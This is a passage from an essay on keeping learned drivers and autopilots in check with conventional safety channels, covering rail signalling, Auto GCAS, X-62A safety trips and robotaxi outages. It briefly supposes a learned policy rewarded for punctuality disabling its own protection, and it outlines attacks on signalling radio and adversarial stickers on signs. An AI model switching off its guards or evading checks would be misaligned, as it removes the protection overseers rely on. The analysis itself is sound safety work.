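So far the team has written 22 of the 43, or 15% of the full list. It has also written 60 rules of its own for the data's internal consistency.

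In the main test, the solver took about five minutes to apply 42 rules to a file containing deliberate errors. The file broke seven rules, each because of a planted error, and satisfied 28. The other seven did not apply to anything in the file. The solver also applied three rules to a small, realistic layout and found no errors. All the data came from the company's own demonstrations, so there is no evidence yet of how many mistakes the method would find on a working line.

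A rule about every speed restriction is automatically true of an empty list, so a checker that reported only pass or fail could have passed the empty memory on the Cambrian line. Lecomte and Germain's solver reports "nothing to check" as a separate result, which gives an engineer reason to ask why the list is empty.

Rules of this kind compare one part of the data with another. They can reject a negative speed limit, but a limit of 160 km/h where the points allow only 100 will pass unless another entry contradicts it. Catching that error requires comparing the data with the design of the points or a survey of the track.

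### When a language model helps prepare the data

Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote the rules for this system and helped build the converter. Lecomte and Germain want such a model to remain an assistant whose every proposal must pass the solver or simulator and then a human reviewer. In the next version, a signalling engineer could use ordinary language to request a change. The model would propose an edit, the solver would test the affected rules, and the engineer would confirm the result.

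The model made plausible mistakes, such as confusing a position along one stretch of track with a position on the whole line. The checks and reviewers caught the ones the team reports. The team's main example of the checks at work is a test scenario written by Claude, which the simulator rejected because it lacked a fingerprint, a code calculated from the file's contents. This is good evidence that the simulator rejects incomplete files, but weak evidence that the system would stop a wrong but believable speed limit.

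Under the definition used so far, a channel is non-learned only if no fact passes through a trained model on its way to the machine. A channel fails this definition if a model reads survey photographs and writes speed limits into its table, and the only check is that the numbers have the right format. The table then contains the model's conclusions, even if it is stored in a conventional database.

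If someone checks each entry the model suggests against a source the model did not produce, the entry depends on that source, and the model only saves typing. To test whether a channel meets this standard, engineers can imagine replacing the model with one that makes the worst possible suggestions. If the checks would still keep dangerous entries out, the channel is non-learned for safety purposes.

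The checks will miss some errors. Suppose a model drafts 10,000 entries and gets 1% of them wrong. If the rules catch 60 of the 100 errors and a reviewer catches 90% of the other 40, four wrong entries reach the railway. The reviewer's 90% is the least dependable of these figures, because people who have approved thousands of correct entries tend to look less closely at the next one.

Those four errors are still easier to deal with than errors made on the train. Each is in one place in a file, has the same effect every time, and is gone once someone corrects it, whereas a perception model can make a new error with each image.

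If the same model drafts both the data and the rules and misreads a clause of the specification, the wrong entry will satisfy the wrong rule. Busard and colleagues avoided this at Namêche by writing their rules by hand from the track plan. Lecomte and Germain have a human compare each rule with its clause, but they acknowledge that a wrong rule lets errors through.

### Attacks that stop trains and attacks that release them

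The failures at Fort Totten and on the Cambrian line were accidental. Athar and colleagues point out that traditional fail-safe design deals with random, independent faults, whereas an attacker can invent plausible data, replay genuine messages or cause several failures at once. A target such as 1E-9 an hour therefore does not measure protection against attack.

The most important distinction is between attacks that stop trains and attacks that could let them move when they shouldn't. In Poland in 2023, attackers reportedly stopped trains by broadcasting the radio signal that triggers an emergency stop. The signal carried no proof of who had sent it, so the attackers did not need to break into the railway's computers.

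Accepting an emergency stop command from anyone makes some sense, because a false stop usually causes only a delay, while rejecting a genuine one could kill people. But an attacker who can repeat the signal can halt traffic over a wide area.

American freight trains have a device on the last wagon that exchanges radio messages with the locomotive and can apply the brakes from the rear. In a July 2025 advisory, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that the link's authentication was too weak to block forged brake commands. These could stop a train suddenly or, in the agency's assessment, cause its brakes to fail. The railway industry plans to replace the equipment.

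To release a train, an attacker would have to forge a permission or a report that a permission depends on. An interlocking rejects a request for a conflicting route whether or not the request is forged, but it has much less protection against a forged report that a section is clear. In the Fort Totten accident, a faulty amplifier produced a signal that had the same effect as such a report.

| What the attacker does | Direct effect | Type |
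| --- | --- | --- |
| Jams the radio | Trains lose contact and eventually stop | Stops |
| Forges an emergency stop | Trains brake | Stops |
| Forges a brake command to the last wagon | Sudden braking, possibly brake failure | Usually stops, not always safely |
| Forges a movement authority | A train may enter occupied track | Releases |
| Removes a speed restriction | A train runs too fast | Releases |
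| Falsifies a track-occupancy report | The interlocking may clear a route into a train | Releases |

Attackers have already gone beyond stopping vehicles. Athar and colleagues list a 2008 tram derailment in Łódź in which someone reportedly used a modified remote control to influence the points. A lock that holds the points in place while a vehicle is on them guards against this, whoever sends the command.

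ETCS authenticates the radio messages that carry movement authorities. The train and the radio block centre share a secret key, and the sender uses it to calculate a code from the contents of each message. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. Time stamps help it reject old messages. An attacker without the key can still jam the radio, but that stops trains rather than letting them proceed.

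This protection depends on keeping the keys secret, and it covers only the radio link. Balises carry error-detecting codes but no secret-key code. Athar and colleagues also warn that a compromised supplier or software update could affect many functions that appear independent. Authentication cannot correct data that are wrong at the source. On the Cambrian line, the genuine radio block centre sent the movement authorities that lacked speed restrictions.

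### Doctored images

A learned perception system is vulnerable in a different way, because anyone who can place an object in front of its camera can influence its input. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. An image classifier identified it as a speed limit sign in most of the frames they filmed from a moving car. They attacked only the classifier, not a complete vehicle, but this kind of error is dangerous because it turns a command to stop into permission to continue.

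ETCS detects forged radio messages by checking a code made with a secret key. Light carries no such code, so a camera has no equivalent check. Signing the sensor's measurements, as in Certified Control, proves that they came from the sensor, but not that the sign it measured was unaltered. A model may also classify an altered sign with high confidence, so the attack can go undetected.

A disadvantage of radio signalling is that a stolen key or a corrupted data file could affect every train on a line, while a sticker affects only the trains that pass it. An attacker could put up many stickers, but would have to visit each place.

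The harm a doctored image can do depends on what the perception system is allowed to decide. The Dutch test train had to read lineside signals with a camera, so an altered signal could in principle have made it read "stop" as "proceed". If the movement authority arrives by authenticated radio instead, a doctored image cannot extend it. The attacker can still invent an obstacle, which stops the train, or hide a real one. Hiding a person is more serious, because the signalling provides no backup.

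## When stopping is not safe, and when protection is switched off

Most of the safeguards described so far stop the train. Even a forged emergency stop is tolerable, because a stationary train is usually out of danger. The argument for an outside channel depends on this, since its last premise is that the guard can force a safe action in time. That premise holds for most trains on open track, but it can fail in a tunnel, in the air or at a crowded junction. Needless stops also give people a reason to switch the guard off.

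### What counts as a safe state

A single train is in a safe state once the hazard that triggered the guard has gone. For a whole system, the state must also stay safe until help arrives, and stopping must not create a worse danger for someone else, such as a patient in an ambulance stuck behind a stalled car.

Engineers call a system fail-safe if it can stay safe by shutting down after a fault, and fail-operational if it has to keep working. Fail-operational systems need more equipment. If two computers on a train disagree, the train can brake without finding out which is wrong. To keep moving, it has to identify the correct one, usually with the help of a third computer. A train's brakes also come on when their air pipe loses pressure, much as a track-circuit relay drops when it loses current, but a loss of power can't keep a train moving to the next station.

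An airliner has to be fail-operational because it is safe only after landing, whereas a small drone over empty ground can cut its motors. A learned autopilot on an airliner therefore needs a backup that can reach a runway and land, either a pilot or a conventional autopilot. Such an autopilot is much more complicated than a brake controller, so it is harder to prove correct, and it has to work for longer. A device with a failure rate of 1E-5 an hour has about a 1 in 6 million chance of failing during the minute it takes to stop a train, but the chance is 180 times as high over a three-hour diversion.

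### Fire in a tunnel

European rules for passenger trains assume there is a driver. When a passenger sets off the alarm, the driver sees and hears a warning, and the brakes come on if the driver doesn't acknowledge it within 10 seconds. The driver can then override the braking or start the train again.

On a driverless train, the alarm might go to a control centre instead. Foreste and Viacava point out that the train may not be able to reach the centre everywhere on the line, and that braking when nobody answers could be dangerous in a tunnel or with a fire on board. There may be no answer only because the tunnel has cut off the radio.

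Suppose a train catches fire 3 km from the end of a tunnel. At 80 km/h, it would be outside in two and a quarter minutes. If it stopped, passengers walking at 1 metre per second would need 50 minutes to get out, possibly through smoke. The safety team therefore proposes that the train run on to a station or rescue point, then open its doors for evacuation.

ATP can't guarantee that a burning train keeps moving, because it can cut traction but not supply it. The train keeps moving only if the driving module works, and the specification assumes that this module needs only Basic Integrity. Foreste and Viacava leave open whether to raise the module's integrity level or let the processing module handle traction commands during a fire.

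Raising the level would be especially hard if the driving module were a learned policy. But getting out of a tunnel doesn't take much skill. A hand-written controller could hold a steady speed and stop at a rescue point whose position it had stored. The track ahead would also have to be free, because ATP will correctly stop a burning train behind another train. An operator could avoid this by holding each train outside until its route through the tunnel is clear, but it would then run fewer trains.

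### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo robotaxis stopped in traffic lanes and at intersections where the lights were out. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of intersections and other cars had to swerve around them.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. But the cars sometimes request confirmation before proceeding, and the outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog built up and some cars waited where they were.

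The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) summarised the city's account after a hearing in March 2026. At least three robotaxis directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car manually.

SFCTA also says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably a count of stops rather than cars. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news outlet, reports 1,593 stoppages in Waymo's data for the state regulator, and just over 800 cars in the outage zone. It also reports that city staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

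Waymo and city officials agree that slow answers from remote staff kept cars in the road. Waymo apologised at the hearing, but stressed the unusual scale of the outage and said its confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages. City officials called the response times unacceptable and objected to first responders having to move the cars.

A person who answers within seconds is a good fallback for one confused car, but the whole fleet shares the same remote assistants. Waymo has about 70. If 20 are on duty and each request takes a minute, they can handle 20 requests a minute. If 25 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by five cars a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and the last will wait another 15 minutes.

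A single power cut can therefore leave many cars needing help at once. It can also make that help unavailable. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals.

Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park. A parked car is much safer than one stopped in a traffic lane, but parking requires steering and perception, so it depends on the learned system. Waymo is also giving its cars information about outages so that they cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. This should mean fewer stops but also less human checking, and Waymo gives no figure for the effect on collisions.

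A stopped car may not stay safe for long, either. After fireworks on 4 July 2026, heavy traffic stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco's Presidio district. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The mayor then asked for statewide standards for autonomous vehicles during major events and emergencies, as ABC7's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports.

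### Running trains when the signalling fails

Railways have long had procedures, known as degraded working, for moving trains when the signalling channel fails. A dead track circuit shows its section as occupied, so the signal stays red even if the track is empty. To avoid blocking the line, the signaller can authorise a driver to pass the red signal, but the driver must go slowly enough to stop short of anything on the track.

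ETCS has modes for different amounts of protection. Foreste and Viacava assume that driverless trains may use only the first two in this table.

| ETCS mode | What ETCS enforces | What prevents a collision with another train | Driverless running |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full Supervision | Movement authority and all speed limits | The signalling | Allowed |
| On Sight | Movement authority and a low speed ceiling | Whoever or whatever is watching the track | Allowed |
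| Staff Responsible | A speed ceiling, and sometimes a maximum distance | The driver, following the signaller's instructions | Not allowed |

This rule keeps a learned driver inside a movement authority at all times, so a driverless train without an authority cannot move until it receives a new one or a person takes over.

In On Sight mode, the obstacle detector also has to find other trains, a job the signalling normally does. With the delay and braking rate used earlier, a train needs 75 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 121 metres from 40 km/h. The Dutch test system detected other trains at about 75 metres.

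A few such movements can account for most of the collision risk. Suppose trains on a line run for 100,000 hours a year and the signalling causes one collision per billion hours, or one every 10,000 years. Suppose also that 100 journeys a year include a movement on sight, that another train is in the way on 10 of them, and that the driver or detector misses it one time in 100. These movements add one collision every 10 years.

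Low speed makes these collisions less severe, since a train at 30 km/h has less than 4% of the kinetic energy it has at 160 km/h. But a channel that often fails by showing "occupied" is a safety problem as well as a nuisance, because each failure can lead to another movement on sight.

### What a needless stop costs

A needless stop usually delays more than one train. Suppose trains are due every three minutes and must be at least two minutes apart, which leaves one minute of slack between them. If a false alarm delays one train by five minutes, the next four are late by four, three, two and one, for a total of 15 minutes. With a delay of D minutes and slack of b minutes, the total is

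D(D + b) / 2b

when D is a multiple of b. A delay of 10 minutes therefore causes 55 minutes in total.

The operator can add slack by running a train every four minutes instead. A five-minute delay then leads to only nine minutes of lateness in total, but the line carries 15 trains an hour instead of 20.

The six-channel obstacle detector described earlier would stop each train needlessly about once a week. In a fleet of 100 trains, that is about 14 stops a day, or about three and a half hours of delay if each causes 15 minutes. If each train also has one justified stop a year, about 98% of its stops are needless. Staff who know this from experience will tend to treat the next stop as a fault too.

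### Wootton Bassett, 2015

On 7 March 2015, a steam-hauled charter train passed a red signal near Wootton Bassett in Wiltshire and stopped across a junction. A passenger train had gone through the junction 44 seconds before the steam train passed the signal. Nobody was hurt.

The locomotive, *Tangmere*, dated from 1947 but had two modern safety systems. The Automatic Warning System (AWS) sounded a horn before restrictive signals and some speed restrictions, and applied the brakes if the driver didn't respond within 2.7 seconds. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) braked a train that approached a red signal too fast or passed it. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016) describes how the crew disabled both:

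1. The driver took 4.1 seconds to respond to a warning about a speed restriction, so AWS applied the brakes.
2. The rules required the driver to stop and call the signaller. Instead, the driver alerted the fireman, who opened a valve that cancelled the braking.
3. During this activity, the driver missed a signal warning that the next one was red.
4. About 350 metres before the red signal, TPWS detected that the train was doing 53 mph where its threshold was 45. It demanded the brakes, but the valve was still open and nothing happened.
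5. The driver saw the red signal and braked no more than 230 metres before it. The train stopped 550 metres beyond it.

Witnesses said that neither the driver nor the fireman fully understood that the valve also disabled TPWS, and the cab displays still looked normal. With TPWS working, the train would have overrun the signal by about 420 metres but stopped clear of the passenger train's path.

The bypass disabled TPWS and at the same time made the driver more likely to miss a signal. Multiplying the chance that a driver misses a signal by the chance that TPWS is off would therefore understate the risk.

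Crews had practical reasons for using the valve. The horn was hard to hear in the noisy cab, so unwanted braking was fairly common, and a steam train takes a long time to get moving again. Investigators had recorder data for three earlier days in main-line service, and crews had bypassed AWS braking on two of them. They concluded that bypassing it had almost certainly become accepted practice among some crews.

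Seals on the valve should have exposed the practice, but staff removed them routinely and nobody investigated. The recorder channel that monitored the valve had not worked for at least ten months, and the operator did not routinely check recorder data anyway.

Switching a guard off can matter far more than how reliable it is. If a guard fails on one demand in 10,000 but staff keep it switched off 1% of the time, it misses about one demand in 100, even if demands are no more frequent while it is off.

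### Santiago de Compostela, 2013

A railway company can also switch protection off as a matter of policy. On 24 July 2013, a high-speed train derailed on a curve outside Santiago de Compostela in Spain, killing about 80 people. It entered the curve at around 180 km/h, although the limit was 80 km/h. The driver had been on the phone to the conductor and had lost track of the train's position.

The train carried ETCS equipment, but after reliability problems the operator, Renfe, had switched it off on this type of train with the agreement of Adif, which manages the tracks. That left an older system, ASFA, which checked how drivers responded to signals. The signals were clear, and ASFA did not enforce the speed limit on the curve.

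Switching ETCS back on might not have been enough, because the trackside equipment ended a few kilometres before the curve. The driver would have had to respond to the handover to ASFA, which might have reminded them to brake. But only equipment covering the approach to the curve could have enforced the limit. With the delay and braking rate used earlier, a train needs about 2 km to slow from 200 km/h to 80 km/h.

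Non-learned channels are best at handling hazards like a curve with a fixed speed limit. After the accident, Adif installed trackside equipment to enforce a lower speed on the approach.

### Access to the off switch

Trains need a way to isolate their protection, because a faulty unit could otherwise leave a train blocking the line. At Wootton Bassett, however, the driver was able to have the protection disabled while the train was moving. A learned policy rewarded for punctuality in training would have a similar incentive to disable protection if it could operate the switch, so the switch should be out of its reach.

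People who can reach the switch will still feel pressure to use it. A separate conventional device could reduce that pressure by limiting the train to 40 km/h whenever its protection is off. The train could still clear the line, but 20 km would take 30 minutes instead of 7.5 minutes at 160 km/h. Switching off the protection to avoid a five-minute stop would then delay the train more than the stop would.

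## Outside data for cars and aircraft

Pilots also switch off safety systems. By 2014, the US Air Force had put six different ground-warning systems on its F-16 fighters without changing the accident rate. Amy Burns, who managed the research programme behind their successor, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the systems often warned too early, so pilots ignored them or turned them off. The warnings also could not help a pilot who had passed out in a hard turn.

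The successor, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), takes control of the aircraft and pulls it up. The Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014. It is probably aviation's closest equivalent to ATP, because it compares the aircraft's position with stored data and intervenes at the last moment when it can still prevent a crash.

### A braking curve for aircraft

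Burns describes the sequence as follows:

1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital terrain map.
2. In flight, satellite and inertial navigation supply the aircraft's position.
3. The computer builds a profile of the highest ground ahead.
4. It constantly recalculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.
5. If that path would hit the ground, the system takes over, flies the manoeuvre and hands control back.

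In tests, pilots diving at the ground didn't want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The designers therefore set the system to act only when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained. That is too late for most pilots to save themselves, but it means the system hardly ever interrupts an intentional dive.

A fixed trigger height would not work as well. An aircraft that dives at angle γ and speed v, then pulls up at n times gravity, loses a height of roughly

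h = v² × (1 − cos γ) / ((n − 1) × g)

At 200 m/s and 5 g, an aircraft loses about 140 metres pulling out of a 30-degree dive and 510 metres pulling out of a 60-degree one, before allowing for the time needed to roll level. A trigger set at 510 metres would therefore interrupt many harmless shallow dives, while one set at 140 metres would be too late for a steep dive. The F-22 still uses a preset height because its programme office kept the recovery manoeuvre but dropped the terrain scanning.

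The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS details* describes an open version, openGCAS, which calculates three escape paths: straight up, climbing left and climbing right. It waits until all three are about to become unsafe, then flies the last one that is still safe. To allow for errors in position and prediction, it looks up the highest ground within a circle around each predicted point and adds a buffer of a couple of hundred feet, much as ETCS brakes for the furthest position the train could have reached.

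ETCS brakes the train if its own equipment may have failed. OpenGCAS instead does nothing if, for example, the instrument that measures the aircraft's attitude is faulty, because a violent pull-up in the wrong direction could cause the crash it is meant to prevent. It also does not intervene during landing, when the aircraft has to descend to the ground.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The counts probably date from different times. They are better evidence than an accident-free record, because in each save the system was needed and worked. The US Navy is now adopting it, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

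Airliners rely on warnings instead, which seem to have worked. The US business aviation association NBAA (2026) credits them with a 98% fall in airline crashes into terrain over two decades, although other aspects of airline flying also improved in that time. A learned policy could ignore a warning as easily as a pilot can, so the automatic version is the relevant one.

The Auto GCAS calculation does not depend on who is flying. Terrain is also nearly ideal for a non-learned channel, because surveyors can measure it in advance and it barely changes, apart from the occasional new mast or crane. The system is weakest when it returns control. A pilot who blacked out may wake up during the recovery, but a learned policy that dived because of a training flaw may dive again. An uncrewed aircraft would therefore need a further rule, such as keeping a conventional autopilot in control after the first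 recovery.

### Learned agents on the X-62A

The US Air Force Test Pilot School has put learned policies inside a guard of this general kind. Its X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that can run experimental control software. According to The Air Current, the X-62A's "safety trips" monitor over 200 limits on its flight. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot.

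The safety trips date from the late 1990s, and the school didn't change them when it upgraded the aircraft for machine learning in 2022. Bill Gray, its chief test pilot, called the AI agents "completely unproven robots", yet the school rated every test flight low risk. The flights illustrate the argument for an outside channel, because the school relied on the limits and didn't need to understand the agents.

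In December 2022, agents from two research programmes flew the X-62A on 12 test flights against simulated opponents. AFRL reports that engineers could switch agents in minutes, and fly an agent, update it and fly it again within hours. A software update normally puts earlier test results in doubt, but here the results that mattered for safety came from tests of the trips, which the update didn't change.

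In September 2023 the aircraft fought mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, often coming within 2,000 feet of it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the agents had taught themselves in billions of simulated runs. The early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so the team added one before the live flights. Without that rule, an agent that had learned to win by pulling too hard would presumably have kept triggering the trips.

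The safety pilots could disengage the AI at any time, and Edwards Air Force Base says they never had to during the dogfights. That statement covers only disengagements by the pilots, not automatic trips. The flights were far too few to establish a low failure rate, but they support the more modest claim that a guard built decades earlier for other experiments could make it acceptable to fly an agent nobody could certify.

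It could do so partly because a human pilot took control when the guard tripped. An uncrewed aircraft has no such fallback.

### A guard that shares control

One alternative is to let the guard fly the aircraft for as long as necessary. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Guardrails, a system that mixes the pilot's commands with commands from a hand-written backup manoeuvre. The main backup in the tests was a level 180-degree turn, which takes the aircraft away from a boundary without changing its altitude.

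The computer predicts what would happen if the backup began now, and calculates a margin h, which is zero when the backup would only just stay within the limits. The command that reaches the aircraft is

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how early the system starts to intervene. When βh is 3, the backup contributes 5% of the command. At 0.1 it contributes 90%, and at zero the pilot has no influence. If the mathematical model of the aircraft is accurate, this keeps the aircraft within its limits whatever the pilot does.

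The team flew it on the X-62A in September 2024, covering 14 test scenarios in five flights. A human pilot tried to break the limits, for example by trying to climb above 22,700 feet and then dive below 18,700, but the aircraft stayed between those altitudes. In another test, the limit was 4 g, and the measured force exceeded it by a fraction of a g because the aircraft took a moment to follow its commands. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 scenarios as successes, which is reasonable if operators set the limit a little below the one the aircraft must not exceed. The proof also needs some margin because their model treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind.

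These tests had a person at the controls. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a similar guard around a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in simulation. Aerospace Testing International reports that in April 2026 the X-62A carried an outside company's autonomous agent in a campaign that also tested new rules to stop autonomous aircraft from crossing limits set by the user. D'Urso's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026) reports flight tests of ordinary F-16s converted to carry AI, again with humans supervising.

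### What a transponder can and cannot reveal

Other aircraft are harder to locate than the ground because no survey can record where they will be. Airliners find them with the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which sends radio queries. A transponder on the other aircraft automatically replies with its altitude, and the delay before the reply arrives gives its distance. If two aircraft get too close, TCAS issues an instruction to the pilots to climb or descend.

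TCAS uses no trained model and works in cloud and darkness. But it detects only aircraft with working transponders, so it misses a glider without one, a flock of birds, or a fighter with its transponder off. It treats a missing reply as empty sky, whereas a track circuit that loses its signal shows "occupied".

TCAS also withholds its climb and descend instructions close to the ground, where a descent could be fatal. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided at low altitude near Washington, killing 67 people. Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level* reports an MIT simulation that replayed the accident's geometry with several collision-avoidance systems. Only ACAS-Xr, a newer design for helicopters, consistently avoided the collision. This result is encouraging, but the simulation covered only one encounter.

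Fighters need more options than "climb" or "descend", so the Air Force's automatic collision-avoidance system chooses among nine manoeuvres. The aircraft coordinate their manoeuvres by radio. The system was designed for training, where the aircraft often carry pods that can link them, but enemy aircraft won't carry these pods.

The two guards could also conflict. The ground system's pull-up could take an aircraft into the path of another, and the air system's escape could take it into a hill. The laboratory therefore had to start a third project to combine them. Train designers rarely face this conflict, because nearly every guard on a train responds by braking.

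On the ground, newer cockpit alerts use positions that aircraft determine by satellite and broadcast to one another. The Star's *Airport runway close calls spur hopes for wider adoption of cockpit alert* (2025) describes one that warns pilots directly if another aircraft on or near the runway could cause a collision within 30 seconds. As with moving blocks on a railway, each vehicle's safety depends on the positions that other vehicles report for themselves.

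### A sign detector and an airport map

A learned system may use a camera to find airport hazards even when those hazards don't move. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses a neural network that detects No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis and alerts the crew if they are about to enter a prohibited area.

The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 m/s), the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft at 6 m/s², so it needs about 66 metres to stop. The detector has to find the sign from at most 85 metres away, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to confirm it. In that time the network processes 12 images, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of them.

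The safety target is to miss no more than one sign in 5,000. Pai shows that the network can meet it while missing the sign in 10% of individual images. The system fails only if at least seven of the 12 images are misses, and if the misses are independent, the chance of that is

Σ C(12, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(12−k), summed from k = 7 to 12 ≈ 0.00005

or one in 20,000. A mediocre detector thus becomes a fairly good one, by the same multiplication as in the six-channel obstacle detector for trains.

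Pai states the independence assumption openly, but it is a strong assumption for images taken a tenth of a second apart. If low sun hides the sign in all 12 images on 1% of approaches, and the network misses 9% of images otherwise, the average miss rate per image is still about 10%. But the system then misses at least one sign in 100, which is 50 times the target, and extra frames from the same camera would not prevent the misses caused by glare.

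The target is also lenient because the pilot is looking out of the window too, so a lost alert counts as a minor failure in Pai's analysis. If a learned policy replaced the pilot, the detector would need a much stricter target.

But airport staff already know where aircraft may not go. A map could store the edges of these areas, and a conventional program could compare them with the aircraft's satellite position. With a position error of up to 10 metres, the program would have to act 76 metres from the edge, and it could do so in thick fog. The table compares the two methods.

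| Situation | Camera and trained detector | Map and satellite position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fog or low sun hides the sign | Likely to miss it | Unaffected |
| The airport closed a taxiway this morning | Can detect a new sign | Misses the closure until someone updates the map |
| The position is wrong by the distance between two taxiways | Unaffected | May apply the wrong taxiway's rules |
| Someone jams the satellite signal | Unaffected | Loses its position, and must report that |
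| A truck is parked on the taxiway | Not trained to find it | Not on the map |
| The controller has not cleared the aircraft to cross a runway | No information | No information |

I would let either source trigger the alert, since they fail in different conditions, and accept some extra false alarms.

The gap in the last row is the more serious one. Permission to cross a runway usually reaches the cockpit as speech over the radio. If a learned pilot has to recognise the words, the permission passes through a trained model, as the lineside signals did when the Dutch test train read them. Sending the clearance as authenticated data would avoid this and give the aircraft something much closer to a movement authority.

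### Speed limits on the road

Since July 2024, every new car sold in the EU has had to include intelligent speed assistance, which works out the speed limit and reacts if the driver exceeds it. Most designs combine a stored map with a camera that reads signs. The car may sound a warning, push the accelerator pedal back against the driver's foot or reduce engine power. The driver can override any of these by pressing harder on the pedal, and can switch the system off until the car is next started.

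The EU's technical rules for approving a car require the system to determine the correct speed limit over at least 90% of a test route. A car that only just passed could have the wrong limit for 1,500 of the 15,000 km it drove in a year. That error rate is tolerable for a reminder but would be far too high for a guard that a learned driver couldn't override.

Most speed limits stay the same for years, but roadworks can change one overnight, and some apply only in rain, at certain hours or to lorries. A camera can read a roadworks sign but may also read one meant for the exit lane. A road authority sets the limit, a map company copies it and a carmaker installs the copy, but none of them takes responsibility for the whole chain, whereas a railway does for its track data.

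For a car, a wrong speed limit can also be dangerous whether it is too high or too low. A train that receives too low a limit through ETCS runs late, but a car on a motorway that picks up a 30 km/h limit from the road alongside and brakes hard may be hit by the lorry behind. A guard for a learned driver would do better to cut the power gently and keep hard braking for other hazards. The map would be more reliable as the source of a generous cap, such as the national maximum, which almost never changes. This cap would rule out only gross speeding, but the guard could enforce it with confidence.

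### Detailed maps and broadcast traffic lights

Robotaxi companies such as Waymo use detailed maps that record lanes, kerbs, crossings and traffic lights to within centimetres. These maps give the expected position of a stop line before it comes into view. They go out of date whenever a crew changes the road markings at a junction, so the car's sensors have to detect the difference.

Map errors can contribute to crashes. In May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a telephone pole in a Phoenix alley. Its software had underestimated the damage that hitting the pole could cause, and its map didn't mark the edge of the roadway there as a hard boundary. Waymo recalled the fleet's software and corrected both problems.

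A map like this is only partly non-learned, because companies often use trained models to label the data. On most robotaxis, the map is an input to the learned driver, so it limits the driver only if a separate guard enforces it.

Some traffic lights broadcast their state by radio. Several times a second, the controller that switches the lamps sends the colour for each lane and the expected time of the next change. This message doesn't depend on the car's camera, so low sun or a sticker can't alter the colour it reports. Because the controller sets the colour, it can report it as fact, but the time of the next change is often a forecast because many lights respond to waiting traffic.

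A road junction has a partial equivalent of a railway interlocking. A separate device in the roadside cabinet monitors the lamps and forces them to flash if two conflicting directions show green together. But it doesn't check that the junction is empty before a light turns green, and it can't keep the light red while a car is stalled in the middle. A broadcast "green" is therefore much weaker than a movement authority. Most junctions don't broadcast at all, and a power cut like San Francisco's can stop the broadcasts from those that do.

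A guard could still stop the car whenever the message is "red", whatever the car's cameras show, but it would not treat "green" alone as permission to proceed.

### Waymo, Tesla and Wayve

Developers disagree about how much of this outside information a car needs. Waymo combines detailed maps with cameras, radar and lidar. Tesla relies on cameras and a network trained on data from its customers' cars. Wayve, a London company, also trains a network to drive without detailed maps, but it lets carmakers choose the sensors. A Nissan prototype that uses Wayve's software has lidar.

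The argument for Waymo's design is that its sources have trouble in different situations. Lidar works in the dark, and a map shows a stop sign hidden behind a parked van. Waymo also has the strongest published safety record. By September 2025 its cars had covered 127 million miles without a human driver, and the company calculated that they had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same areas.

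The argument for Tesla's and Wayve's designs is that a map can mislead a car as soon as the road changes, and a car that needs a map can't drive anywhere new. People drive unfamiliar roads by sight. Cameras are cheap enough to put on millions of cars, which then supply examples of rare situations that a small fleet may never encounter. If the main weakness is understanding the scene, more training data may help more than another sensor. Wayve's supervised drives in cities it had not mapped are decent evidence that its system's driving skill transfers to new places.

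Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, so its launch is not evidence of a low accident rate. In October 2024, US regulators began investigating Tesla's driver-assistance software after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. These conditions impair every camera on a car at once.

It is unclear how much of Waymo's lead comes from its sensors, because the company also picks its cities, maintains its own cars and employs people to help them remotely. Having three kinds of sensor also doesn't give Waymo a non-learned channel, since trained models interpret the lidar and radar data too. The two camps both depend on learned perception to detect pedestrians, so they differ less than they seem to in how well they can bound a learned driver.

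### The school-bus recall

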